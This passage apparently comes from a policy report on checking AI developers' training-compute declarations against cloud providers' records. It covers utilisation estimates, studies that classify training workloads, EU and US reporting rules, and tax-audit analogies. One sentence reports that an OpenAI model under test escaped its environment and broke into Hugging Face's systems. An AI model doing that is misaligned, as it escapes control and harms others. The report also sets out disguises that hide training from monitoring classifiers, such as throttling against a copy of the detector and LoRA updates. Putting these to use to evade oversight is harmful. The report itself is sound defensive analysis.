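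Lower-precision arithmetic is a bigger problem. Developers can store numbers with fewer bits, which makes each number less exact but the calculation faster. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers at about twice its 16-bit speed, which changes the result for the same 20,000 chips and the same 90 days:

| Length of the numbers | Ceiling | At 40 percent utilisation | Utilisation needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
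| 16 bits | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 65 percent |
| 8 bits | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 32 percent |

Real training jobs mix the two, so the actual figure usually falls between the rows. Billing records don't show the mix. To be sure of its ceiling, a provider has to assume the job used only the faster arithmetic, which doubles the ceiling and makes it less informative. Newer chips also offer 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster still.

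US export rules already contain a way round this problem. They rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Halving the length while doubling the speed leaves the rating unchanged. If a reporting threshold used the same measure, the provider could calculate a single upper limit on the customer's computation without knowing which number format the customer used. But for a developer that can train well with 8-bit numbers, an 8-bit operation contributes more than half as much as a 16-bit one, so developers that adopted 8-bit training could build somewhat better models before reaching the threshold. That drawback seems acceptable because providers could compute the figure.

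A provider with more detailed logs can measure utilisation instead of guessing it. AI chips contain performance counters that record, for instance, how many instructions the chip has executed, and the flow of data to and from a chip's memory also indicates how much it is calculating. If measured utilisation is between 38 and 42 percent, and the provider knows the job used 16-bit numbers, then the customer performed roughly 5.9 to 6.5 × 10^25 operations, which is precise enough to settle whether the run crossed the threshold.

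The most familiar counter, "GPU utilisation" on Nvidia's chips, is a poor measure of how much computation a chip does, because it records only the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all. It can read 100 percent while the chip does less than half the arithmetic it is capable of. Power readings are a rough substitute for the better counters because, as Heim and colleagues point out, power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

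Even a perfect count of a customer's operations can be well above what the final training run used, because developers also make trial runs, restart failed ones and serve finished models to users. Network data helps divide this total into separate jobs. Machines that train one model together exchange data constantly, so if the 20,000 chips fall into four groups with almost no traffic between them, the customer was probably running four jobs, each with a 16-bit ceiling of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But a developer can also save a half-trained model and continue training it later on a different group of machines. That single training run would look like two separate jobs in the network records.

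### Telling training from other work

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the Commerce Department that providers have no way of knowing when a customer trains a model, but the size of the order is one clue. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to show others: tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular patterns of traffic between the chips, and little traffic with the internet. A cluster that serves a chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with users all day.

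When Heim and colleagues wrote, researchers had already trained software to sort jobs by such traces. One group reached 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing types of AI work in records from an MIT computing centre. Heim and colleagues were wary of the result. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and the customers had no reason to hide anything. A 5 percent error rate may also be too high for a provider deciding whether to report a paying customer to the government.

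Three studies from 2026 deal with customers who do. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the closest to the cloud provider's situation. Rahman and Tajdari read nine built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training.

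They then took turns at attack and defence for five rounds, inventing 20 families of disguise and retraining the classifier after each round. Some disguises throttled the chips or padded the job with idle time, and others mixed training with inference. To see how the classifier handled unfamiliar tricks, they left each family out of its training data and then tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2 percent when the attacker had not seen the classifier, and 92.2 percent when the average also included attackers who had seen it.

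The attackers who had seen the classifier were much harder to catch. One ran a copy of it alongside the job, trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30 percent, and switched to other work when the estimate rose above that. At first, such tricks escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on some of them, it caught between 43 and 87 percent of the rest. A provider would therefore want to keep its classifier secret and change it often.

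Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the defender an advantage, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times the energy of running the model on it. That is true, but a provider sees the energy and not the amount of text, so energy use alone can't distinguish training from running the model on three times as much text. Their result for groups of chips is more reassuring. Chips that train together have to exchange their results, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised jobs that used several chips. However, the largest group had eight chips, and a large training run uses thousands of times as many.

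On bare metal, a provider may not be able to read or trust the counters, but a power sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training is easiest to recognise during the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's parameters. The chip mostly moves data during this step, so its power draw dips briefly.

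Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises in another 680 recordings. Even with the tested disguise left out of its training data, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which hid small updates among long stretches of inference, 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule after seeing which disguise the classifier missed most often, so it may do less well against a new disguise.

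The small updates came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. LoRA was the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari too. Developers use it to adapt existing models, and it would be a poor way to train a large new one. The most effective disguise is therefore the least useful for hiding the kind of run that a reporting rule covers.

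Disguising a training run also slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. If the slowdowns were the same on large clusters, a developer that needed 20,000 chips for an open training run would need roughly 28,000 to 65,000 to finish a disguised one in the same time. The provider would see the extra chips on its own invoices and have more reason to ask what they were for.

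The third study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), looks for training in the power use of a whole building. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the building's power rises and falls with it. Inference has no such steady cycle, because requests arrive at random. The frequency of the training cycle drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. It needs a power meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

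The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, by varying enormously how much work the chips do between exchanges. The strongest form of this disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute observations. But large runs last for weeks, and over a single day the method caught 87 percent of the runs using this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. In a small test, training with the disguise also took 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

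All the power data in this study is simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They also note that the meter detects any regular pattern in power use. Some legitimate work produces one, such as running a model over a huge batch of documents. A battery between the chips and the meter could also flatten the signal completely, although a customer renting space in someone else's building would find it hard to install one.

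Cloud providers could do the missing experiment better than anyone, because they own the clusters and the meters and know from their sales teams what many of their customers are doing. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers collect labelled examples on their own hardware, ask each large customer what it intends to run, use the classifier to check the answer, and have a person follow up the doubtful cases. This approach is sensible given that the classifier is wrong a few percent of the time.

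However, none of these classifiers estimates the size of a training run, because each gives only a yes-or-no result. Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy use puts only a loose bound on the amount of computing when someone is trying to hide it. An authority would still have to work out the number of operations from chip-hours and utilisation.

### Reinforcement learning

The distinction between training and running a model is clearest in pre-training, where the model reads text and the computer adjusts its parameters at every step. Developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily, in which the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, or running the model, and it can take most of the computation.

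Honest reinforcement learning therefore resembles one of the disguises Rahman and Tajdari tested, in which training is diluted with two to twenty times as much inference. Their classifier caught disguises from that round 87 to 100 percent of the time when its training data had not included the disguise in question. That suggests detection is possible when the same chips do both training and inference. But developers often use one group of chips to produce attempts and another to update the model. The first group is then doing ordinary inference, and a classifier that labels it as inference is correct, even though the work is part of a training run. If the two groups don't wait for each other, the periodic signal that Kimpson and colleagues look for may also be weaker or missing, and they explicitly exclude such training from their claims.

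*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifying workloads as training or inference works only as long as the two look different at the hardware level, and that this difference may shrink.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say which operation count is right. Suppose the customer with 20,000 H100s uses 15,000 of them to produce attempts and 5,000 to update the model. Utilisation is 10 percent for the first group, because chips producing text one piece at a time sit idle while data is read from memory, and 40 percent for the second. The split and the 10 percent are only illustrative. Over 90 days, the updates take about 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the attempts about 1.2 × 10^25. The developer could declare either 1.5 × 10^25 or 2.7 × 10^25, depending on whether it counts the attempts. The 16-bit ceiling calculated from the provider's invoices is 1.5 × 10^26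 in both cases.

The 2024 proposal defines training so broadly that, on a natural reading, it includes producing the attempts, since the model learns from them. But the draft never mentions the question, and a provider and a developer could easily answer it differently. Counting everything would be better for a cross-check, because the provider can measure the work of both groups of chips without knowing which group changed the model.

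### Confidential computing

Some customers go further to hide their work from the provider. Many recent processors, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides code and data from whoever runs the machine. Providers increasingly offer this as confidential computing. It removes little of the data described so far, since providers don't normally read customers' code. The provider still knows which chips it rented out and for how long, and it can still measure power and the volume of network traffic. It may lose some of the detailed counters, because a counter that shows how a chip is working can also leak information about the hidden work. The provider would then have to guess utilisation.

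The same hardware could also let customers prove facts about their work. The chip can sign a statement about what ran inside the protected area, and the provider or an authority can check the signature without seeing the code or data. According to Heim and colleagues, a customer might use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test or left a certain dataset out of training. A few researchers have tried to extend the method to cover how much computing a training run used, but in 2024 this was among the least developed parts of the field, and nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial service.

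If the method worked, a signed count of operations would be much stronger evidence than a figure the customer typed into a form. But it would cover only the jobs the customer chose to have signed, so a developer could present proof for a small training run and not mention a larger one. The provider's chip-hour records would guard against that, because they cover every chip the customer rented. If the signed jobs account for 30 percent of the chip-hours, the authority can ask what the other 70 percent were used for.

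## Comparing cloud reports with what developers declare

An official can check a developer's declaration against a cloud report only if the developer has made one and both documents contain details that can be compared, such as a number of operations, a date or a company name. Few of the declarations that governments have required or proposed contain all three.

### What developers have to declare

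In the United States, Executive Order 14110 came closest to collecting both cloud reports and developers' declarations. Section 4.2(a) (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing large models to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

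The order set different reporting thresholds for developers and cloud providers. A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences), whatever machines it used. A cloud provider's duty to report also depended on the size of the cluster. A developer could therefore declare a long run on a modest cluster that the cloud provider did not report, even though both had complied.

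Commerce collected some declarations through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule, in the Federal Register (2024), that would have made this reporting regular. The rule would have applied to US persons that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. They would have notified the Bureau of Industry and Security by email every quarter. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It thought between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time.

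The September draft has no field for the number of operations or the dates of a run. It lists topics that the Bureau's questions must address: training activities and their security, the model weights, red-team results, and anything else relevant to safety or national security. The Bureau could have asked for the number of operations and the dates under the first topic, and presumably would have. Without such a question, a notice would show only that a run exceeded 10^26 operations and fell within a window of about nine months. The list also omits the location and power of clusters, although the order had specifically required them.

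Commerce seems not to have finalized the proposal, which lost one of its two legal bases when President Trump revoked Order 14110. The other basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter for national defence. President Obama delegated that power to Commerce in Order 13603, so the department could perhaps still survey developers without a new order, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

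The European Union does require developers to report a number for training compute. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most capable, and its developer has extra duties. The developer (which the Act calls the "provider") must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate this number before they start the main pre-training run. The notification gives the number to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer arrived at it. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent.

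The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which must include the computing used, the training time and the energy consumed. The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation and has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

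A developer's duties to the Commission are less clear for a model that it never intends to release. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's guidelines take a broader view and treat a model's life as beginning with pre-training, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers to notify it "when developing" a model with systemic risk. Both positions make sense for a model that will eventually go on sale, but Huxiu's reading seems more natural for one that stays in the laboratory. Such models can still do harm. Huxiu describes how, in the summer of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

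Laws in three American states mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Huxiu, SB 53 counts retraining towards a model's total computing and the Illinois law covers development as well as deployment, but the main disclosures still come at deployment. These disclosures identify the developer and indicate when it released a model. The laws don't seem to require developers to report the number of operations in a training run or its dates.

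| Declaration | Number of operations | Dates | Name of the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, developers' reports | Only that the model passed the threshold | Ongoing or planned activity | Yes | Revoked |
| September 2024 proposal | Only that the run passed 10^26, unless the Bureau asked for more | A window of about nine months | Yes | Apparently never final |
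| EU notification | Yes | Only the date of the notice | Yes | In force |
| EU technical documentation | Yes | Training time | Yes | In force, available to the AI Office on request |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Only that the developer is large enough | Release of the model | Yes | SB 53 in force, the others from 1 January 2027 |

The EU notification is therefore the best candidate for a cross-check. It also has a lower threshold than Order 14110. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in the Federal Register in September 2024 that "all or virtually all models in use" at the time fell below the order's threshold.

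### Matching one run

Suppose that Polderlicht, an invented developer in Utrecht, rents its chips from a US provider. Suppose also that Commerce has finished the cloud rule with two improvements: a threshold of 10^25 operations, like the EU's, and a closing report of the chip-hours billed. (Under the old interim test the provider would not report this run at all.)

Polderlicht plans a model with 400 billion parameters and will train it on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Commission accepts a standard approximation for some large language models, which is six operations per parameter per token:

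$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

The developer settles this plan on 20 February and notifies the Commission on 6 March. On 10 March it signs a contract for 16,000 H100 chips for 90 days, starting on 26 March. The provider's first report is due by 25 March. Once it arrives, an official can compare the two reports.

The official must first establish that the EU notification and the cloud report concern the same company. The notification comes from the company that will put the model on the market, while the cloud report names whoever signed the contract, which could be a subsidiary that Polderlicht set up to buy computing. If the names differ, the official can look for a link using the beneficial owners, addresses and payment details in the cloud report. The notification need not include ownership information, so the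 official would have to look up Polderlicht's owners in a company register.

The official can't match the run to a particular model, because the cloud report does not name one. The Commission also treats all later training of a model by the same developer as part of that model's lifecycle, so one notified model may involve several rentals. A developer may also use a single rental for several models. It is usually safer to compare the total a developer declared for a period with the total it rented.

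The cloud report gives the run's expected start and end dates, but the EU notification does not, so the official has to request the technical documentation. This shows that training took 80 days, and Polderlicht adds, when asked, that it ran from 1 April to 19 June. The rental ended on 23 June and was ten days longer than the run, which is unsurprising, since engineers have to test a cluster before training and copy their results off it afterwards. If the run had started before the rental, Polderlicht would have had to use chips from somewhere else as well.

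The official then converts the bill into operations. The closing report gives 34.56 million chip-hours, which is 16,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have carried out at most 1.23 × 10^26 operations in total. This example assumes utilisation of between 30 and 50 percent, which gives between 3.7 × 10^25 and 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Polderlicht's figure of 4.3 × 10^25 falls within that range.

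Dividing the declared number by the ceiling gives the same result in a handier form:

$$\text{implied utilisation} = \frac{4.3 \times 10^{25}}{1.23 \times 10^{26}} \approx 35\ \text{percent}$$

An implied utilisation of 35 percent is normal. A figure above 100 percent would be impossible with these chips and this number format, so the developer must have used other chips or a format with fewer bits. A figure of 10 percent would mean that most of the rented capacity either sat idle or did undeclared work.

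The agreement is useful evidence here because Polderlicht calculated its number from the model's design, while the provider's comes from its invoices. The Commission also allows developers to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. If Polderlicht had done that, both numbers would have been based on the same contract, and a match would confirm little beyond the size of the rental. The opening reports have a similar weakness because both are forecasts made before the run. The official should compare the final bill with the updated documentation and treat the March figures mainly as advance notice.

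A developer could still understate its compute by a fairly large amount without being caught. Because the Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent, the official can object only when the declared number, increased by 30 percent, is still below the bottom of the provider's range. Polderlicht could have declared 2.9 × 10^25 operations, a third less than it used, and passed. But it could not plausibly have claimed 9 × 10^24 to stay under the EU's threshold, because that would imply a utilisation of only 7 percent. The comparison is too coarse to audit the declared number but good enough to check whether the developer had to submit a notification.

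When the provider's numbers don't match the developer's, the official has to ask why. It would usually be better to ask the provider for measured utilisation and network records first, before the developer can tailor its explanation to them. The developer can then use its own list of jobs to explain the difference.

### Why honest numbers differ

The Commission's rules for counting operations leave out several kinds of work that a provider bills for:

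- Developers need not count failed experiments that only taught their staff something, or tests of the finished model.
- They need not count the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores another model's attempts in reinforcement learning.
- They need not count operations that a chip repeats to save memory. Training software often throws away intermediate results and recalculates them later, which can add up to a third to the chip's work.

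Other rules make the declared number larger than what one provider can see. If a developer trains on private data that another model generated, it must count the computing used to generate that data, including the samples it threw away. By the same logic, it should probably count all the attempts in reinforcement learning, a question the 2024 cloud proposal left open. A developer that builds on an existing model's weights must also include the computing used to train that model, perhaps years earlier and on another company's machines.

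Some differences between cloud reports and developers' declarations come only from how companies count computation. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which one company may count as one operation and another as two. Manufacturers also advertise a higher peak speed for calculations that skip zeros, and on an H100 it is twice the ordinary one. Either choice can change the result by a factor of two, which is more than most of the false reporting an official would hope to catch. The September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would have counted the combined step as two operations and measured clusters without the speed-up from skipping zeros. The cloud proposal, as AGORA reproduces it, has neither convention, so Commerce would have needed to add them before comparing the two sets of figures.

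The EU also counts every operation equally, however many bits the numbers have. If the US adopted a threshold based on total processing performance, which gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits, an official would need to know the number format to convert between the two counts.

### When only one report arrives

If the cloud provider and the developer both report a run and their figures are consistent, the authority has good evidence that a run of roughly the declared size took place. Other combinations are harder to interpret.

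If the provider reports Polderlicht's run and Polderlicht declares nothing, Polderlicht may be hiding a model, which is what the cross-check is meant to detect. If Polderlicht should have notified the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But there are many innocent explanations. The draft cloud rule covers transactions that "could result" in a large model, so a cautious provider would report contracts that never lead to one. Polderlicht may have cancelled the run, stopped below the threshold, or used the chips to run a finished model. It may also have trained a model that will never go on sale in the EU. The official should treat the report as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a violation.

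If only the developer reports a run, the authority has little reason to suspect the developer, since it volunteered the information. It may have trained in its own data centre or on a foreign cloud. Under the 2024 proposal, every ordinary American developer would have fallen into this group, because the cloud reports excluded US customers. The missing cloud report should worry the authority only when the developer names a US provider that had a duty to report the run. In that case, the provider may have failed to notice the run or decided not to report it.

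Comparing providers' reports with developers' declarations lets the authority estimate how many runs providers miss. Suppose foreign developers declare 20 large runs on US clouds in a year, providers report 18, and 15 runs are on both lists. The providers caught 15 of the 20 declared runs, or 75 percent. If they catch undeclared runs at the same rate, their 18 reports imply about 24 runs in total. The two lists together contain 23 different runs, so about one run is on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

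The estimate assumes that providers catch declared and undeclared runs equally often. But a developer that conceals a run from the Commission will probably try to conceal it from its provider too, so the true number of hidden runs is likely to be higher than the estimate. The invented example also has probably more declared runs than a real year would have, and with only three or four, the estimate would be nearly worthless.

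### Who would hold both reports

Under the American scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have received both sets of reports, but rarely two reports on the same training run. The main exception would have been when a US cloud company trained a large model for a foreign client. The cloud company would then have filed both reports itself, so neither would have been an independent check on the other.

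Heim and colleagues proposed extending the cloud providers' role to domestic customers above the frontier threshold. They argued that governments rely heavily on what AI companies say about themselves and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure that information. They were concerned with domestic safety risks in general, but the extension would also have given the Bureau two reports on the same American developer.

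In Polderlicht's case, the AI Office would have the notification and Commerce would have the cloud report. Neither agency would have both documents unless the two governments agreed to share them, which raises legal problems. Both agencies would normally treat the documents as confidential.

The AI Office has a partial substitute in its power to demand information from developers. It could ask Polderlicht for its cloud contracts and invoices. A genuine invoice is about as informative as a cloud report, and a developer would take a serious risk by forging one. But the developer chooses which invoices to hand over, so it could supply the ones for the declared run and leave out a second contract with a different provider. The invoices can therefore support a declaration, but they are poor evidence that the developer declared everything.

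Alternatively, the cloud provider could check the developer's declaration against its own records, so that no single office holds both reports. One task Heim and colleagues suggest for cloud providers is confirming that customers have complied with compulsory reporting above a computing threshold. The AI Office could, for example, send the provider Polderlicht's declared number and ask whether it is compatible with the provider's records. The provider would answer yes or no without sharing the details. This would work well for declared runs, but the AI Office would have no number to send for an undeclared run, so the provider would have to report it without being asked.

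### Why silence proves little

Now suppose that an authority suspects a developer of training a large model in secret, and no cloud provider has reported anything. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a correct report would have been if the secret run had really taken place. Four conditions have to hold, each with an invented probability:

- the developer rented its chips instead of using its own (0.5);
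- it rented them from a provider that the rule covers (0.7);
- the provider noticed that this was a reportable run (0.8);
- the provider correctly identified the customer (0.9).

Each number is the probability that the condition holds given that the ones above it do, so the overall chance of detection is their product:

$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.25$$

Each factor looks respectable, but together they miss three secret runs out of four.

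Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the authority put the chance of a secret run at 10 percent before looking at the cloud reports. Out of 1,000 such developers, 100 have a secret run, and providers report 25 of them and miss 75. Assume for now that providers report none of the other 900 by mistake. That leaves 975 developers without a report, of whom 75 have a secret run, so the lack of a report lowers the authority's estimate only from 10 percent to 7.7 percent.

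In general, if *p* is the suspicion beforehand and *d* the chance of detection, the suspicion that remains after no report is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If providers had a 90 percent chance of detecting each secret run, they would miss 10 of the 100. Only 1.1 percent of the 910 developers without a report would then have made a secret run, so the authority could reasonably turn its attention elsewhere.

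Better work by the providers would not get it there. The table changes one part of the illustration at a time.

| Change | Chance of detection | Suspicion left after no report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 7.7 percent |
| Providers notice and identify every covered run | 35 percent | 6.7 percent |
| The rule covers every cloud in the world | 36 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Both of these | 50 percent | 5.3 percent |
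| The developer is more likely to use its own chips (rented share 0.2) | 10 percent | 9.1 percent |

Even perfect reports from every cloud provider can't detect more than the half of secret runs that use rented chips. The last row is probably closer to what an authority would face. A developer with something to hide can choose where to train, and it will prefer places that don't report. Using the share of all AI computing that developers rent as the first factor would therefore overstate the chance of catching a dishonest developer.

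A developer that hides one training run in its own data centre will probably hide the next one there too, so the chances of detecting each run are not really independent. If three secret runs each had a 25 percent chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would probably be lower than the roughly 58 percent that independence would give.

A cloud report with no matching declaration is much stronger evidence than the absence of a report. Of the same 1,000 developers, 25 have a secret run that a provider has reported. If 1 percent of the 900 honest developers also have an undeclared run report, for one of the innocent reasons above, that adds 9 more. Of the 34 developers with such reports, 25, or about 74 percent, would then have a secret run. If 5 percent of honest developers had such reports, the figure would fall to 36 percent. Clear counting rules and matching thresholds matter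 because they reduce these innocent mismatches.

Commerce could learn somewhat more from the absence of a cloud report if every provider with a large cluster had to state each quarter that it had hosted no reportable run. The September proposal included a similar rule for developers. Once a developer had reported a large run or cluster, it would have had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report before it could stop. The cloud proposal has no equivalent for training runs. Adding one would make providers check before signing, which would help with runs they fail to notice, but the table suggests the gain would be small.

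A list of large clusters would probably help more, because it would not depend on who rents from whom. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, would have required reports from anyone who possessed a large cluster, including a developer that owned one. An official with such a list could ask what each cluster had been doing, instead of waiting for a cloud provider to report.

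## Whether cloud providers are independent witnesses

A cloud provider's report can correct an AI developer's dishonest declaration only if the provider reports accurately even when the developer doesn't want it to. Nobody seems to have tested whether cloud providers do this. But tax authorities have compared two parties' reports for decades, and economists have run large experiments to find out when the method works.

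### What a second report does to tax returns

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, took a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danes who had filed income tax returns. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and left the other half alone. Employers and banks also report some income, such as wages and interest, to the tax authority. People evaded tax on well under 1 percent of that income, but on around 40 percent of the income for which the authority had only their word. The following year the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people. The letters made people declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on the income that employers and banks also reported, presumably because there was little left to correct.

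The second report may not explain all of this huge difference. The researchers could not choose at random which income employers reported, and a self-employed plumber has chances to take cash that a salaried clerk lacks. The auditors also worked from documents. Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle (2018) point out in *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* that such audits rarely detect wages that the employer and the employee have both left out, so the evasion rate on wages is a lower bound.

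The method worked much less well in Ecuador. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority there began comparing companies' declared revenue with figures from their business customers, card companies, banks and customs. It emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies that seemed to have declared too little and asked them to make corrections. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10 to 20 percent corrected their returns. Some notices never reached the right person, but most companies ignored them, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute.

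The companies that did respond raised their declared revenue substantially, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Since companies pay tax on profit, the authority collected very little extra tax. A sample notice in the study lists declared revenue of $190,500 and revenue of $255,300 according to other sources, a gap of $64,800. At the average rates in the study, a company with that gap would have declared about $60,300 more revenue and $57,900 more costs, which would have raised its tax by about $500. If it had not changed its declared costs, its tax would have risen by about $12,800.

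Companies chose costs that were difficult to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs". An AI developer could do the same with failed experiments and tests of the finished model, which the European Commission's counting rules allow it to leave out. A cloud provider's report limits what the developer can claim about its total computation, but the developer still decides how much of that total counts. Suppose the provider's records show that a customer carried out 10^26 operations, and the customer has declared a model that took 4 × 10^25. The customer can attribute the remaining 6 × 10^25 to failed experiments, and the invoices would not show otherwise.

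Companies' responses also depended on whether the notices gave the tax authority's figure. The first round of notices left it out, and companies that amended their returns added only 36 cents of revenue per dollar of the gap. Later rounds included it, and companies that amended added 93 cents per dollar, with 36 percent of them matching the figure exactly. Many companies seem to have admitted whatever the authority could already prove. An official who finds a mismatch in operations should therefore ask the developer for a full account before revealing the provider's number. If the account falls short of that number, the official learns something about the developer's honesty as well as about the run.

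### When both parties gain from a false report

In Denmark and Ecuador, most of the second parties had little reason to protect the taxpayer, but employers and employees sometimes have a reason to protect each other. In Norway, the tax authority fills in employees' returns using the wages that employers report. If a restaurant pays a waiter partly in cash and neither of them mentions it, the two records still match. In 2014, the top marginal tax on wages was 47.2 percent and the tax on company profits was 27 percent, so the restaurant and the waiter could both gain by sharing the difference.

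Bjørneby and her colleagues worked with the Norwegian Tax Administration to measure how common this was. They randomly assigned 2,462 restaurants, hairdressers, beauty salons and car workshops to an inspection group or a control group. Inspectors arrived unannounced and compared the people at work with a staff register that the business had to update throughout the day. Afterwards, the inspection group reported 18 percent more in wages and 22 percent more employees than the control group. The effect was stronger in businesses with few employees.

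Norway had introduced staff registers in these trades because it thought evasion was easy there, so we can't infer much from the 18 percent about other businesses, such as banks. But the experiment shows that two matching reports can both be wrong, and that fairly cheap visits can make such reports more accurate.

The tax studies suggest that a second party's report is a good check when:

- the second party has its own records and doesn't just pass on what the first party told it;
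- it doesn't gain from the same false statement;
- its report covers the whole of the quantity that matters, including anything the first party may subtract;
- someone might check the report, and both parties know it.

Cloud providers clearly keep their own records, because they need them for billing. The other conditions are harder for them to meet.

### Landlords that own shares in their tenants

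The largest cloud providers own substantial parts of the developers whose training they would report. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the two companies' stakes from the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 IPO. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) and *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) summarise what Microsoft's own filings report about its revenue from OpenAI. *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the size of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and describes its deal with Anthropic.

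| Provider | Developer | What the provider owns | Business between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27 percent | $24.1 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the year to June 2026, and $10 billion in the next three months |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6 percent | At least $110 billion of spending, from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4 percent | At least about $121.3 billion of spending, from April 2026 to July 2033 |
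| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion invested in November 2025, plus shares bought alongside the public sale | $30 billion of spending on Microsoft's cloud |

(Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI includes a share of OpenAI's sales, so it isn't all rent for chips.)

These ties would have mattered little under the 2024 proposal because it left out American customers. They would matter a great deal if Congress extended the reports to cover American developers, as Heim and colleagues suggested, or if the EU's AI Office asked American providers to confirm those developers' declarations.

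At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion. If reporting an undeclared training run lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, Amazon would lose $1.6 billion on paper. Under the 2024 proposal, the largest civil fine for failing to report a $144 million contract would be $288 million. The temptation not to report grows with the provider's stake, which can be a thousand times larger than the contract that determines the fine.

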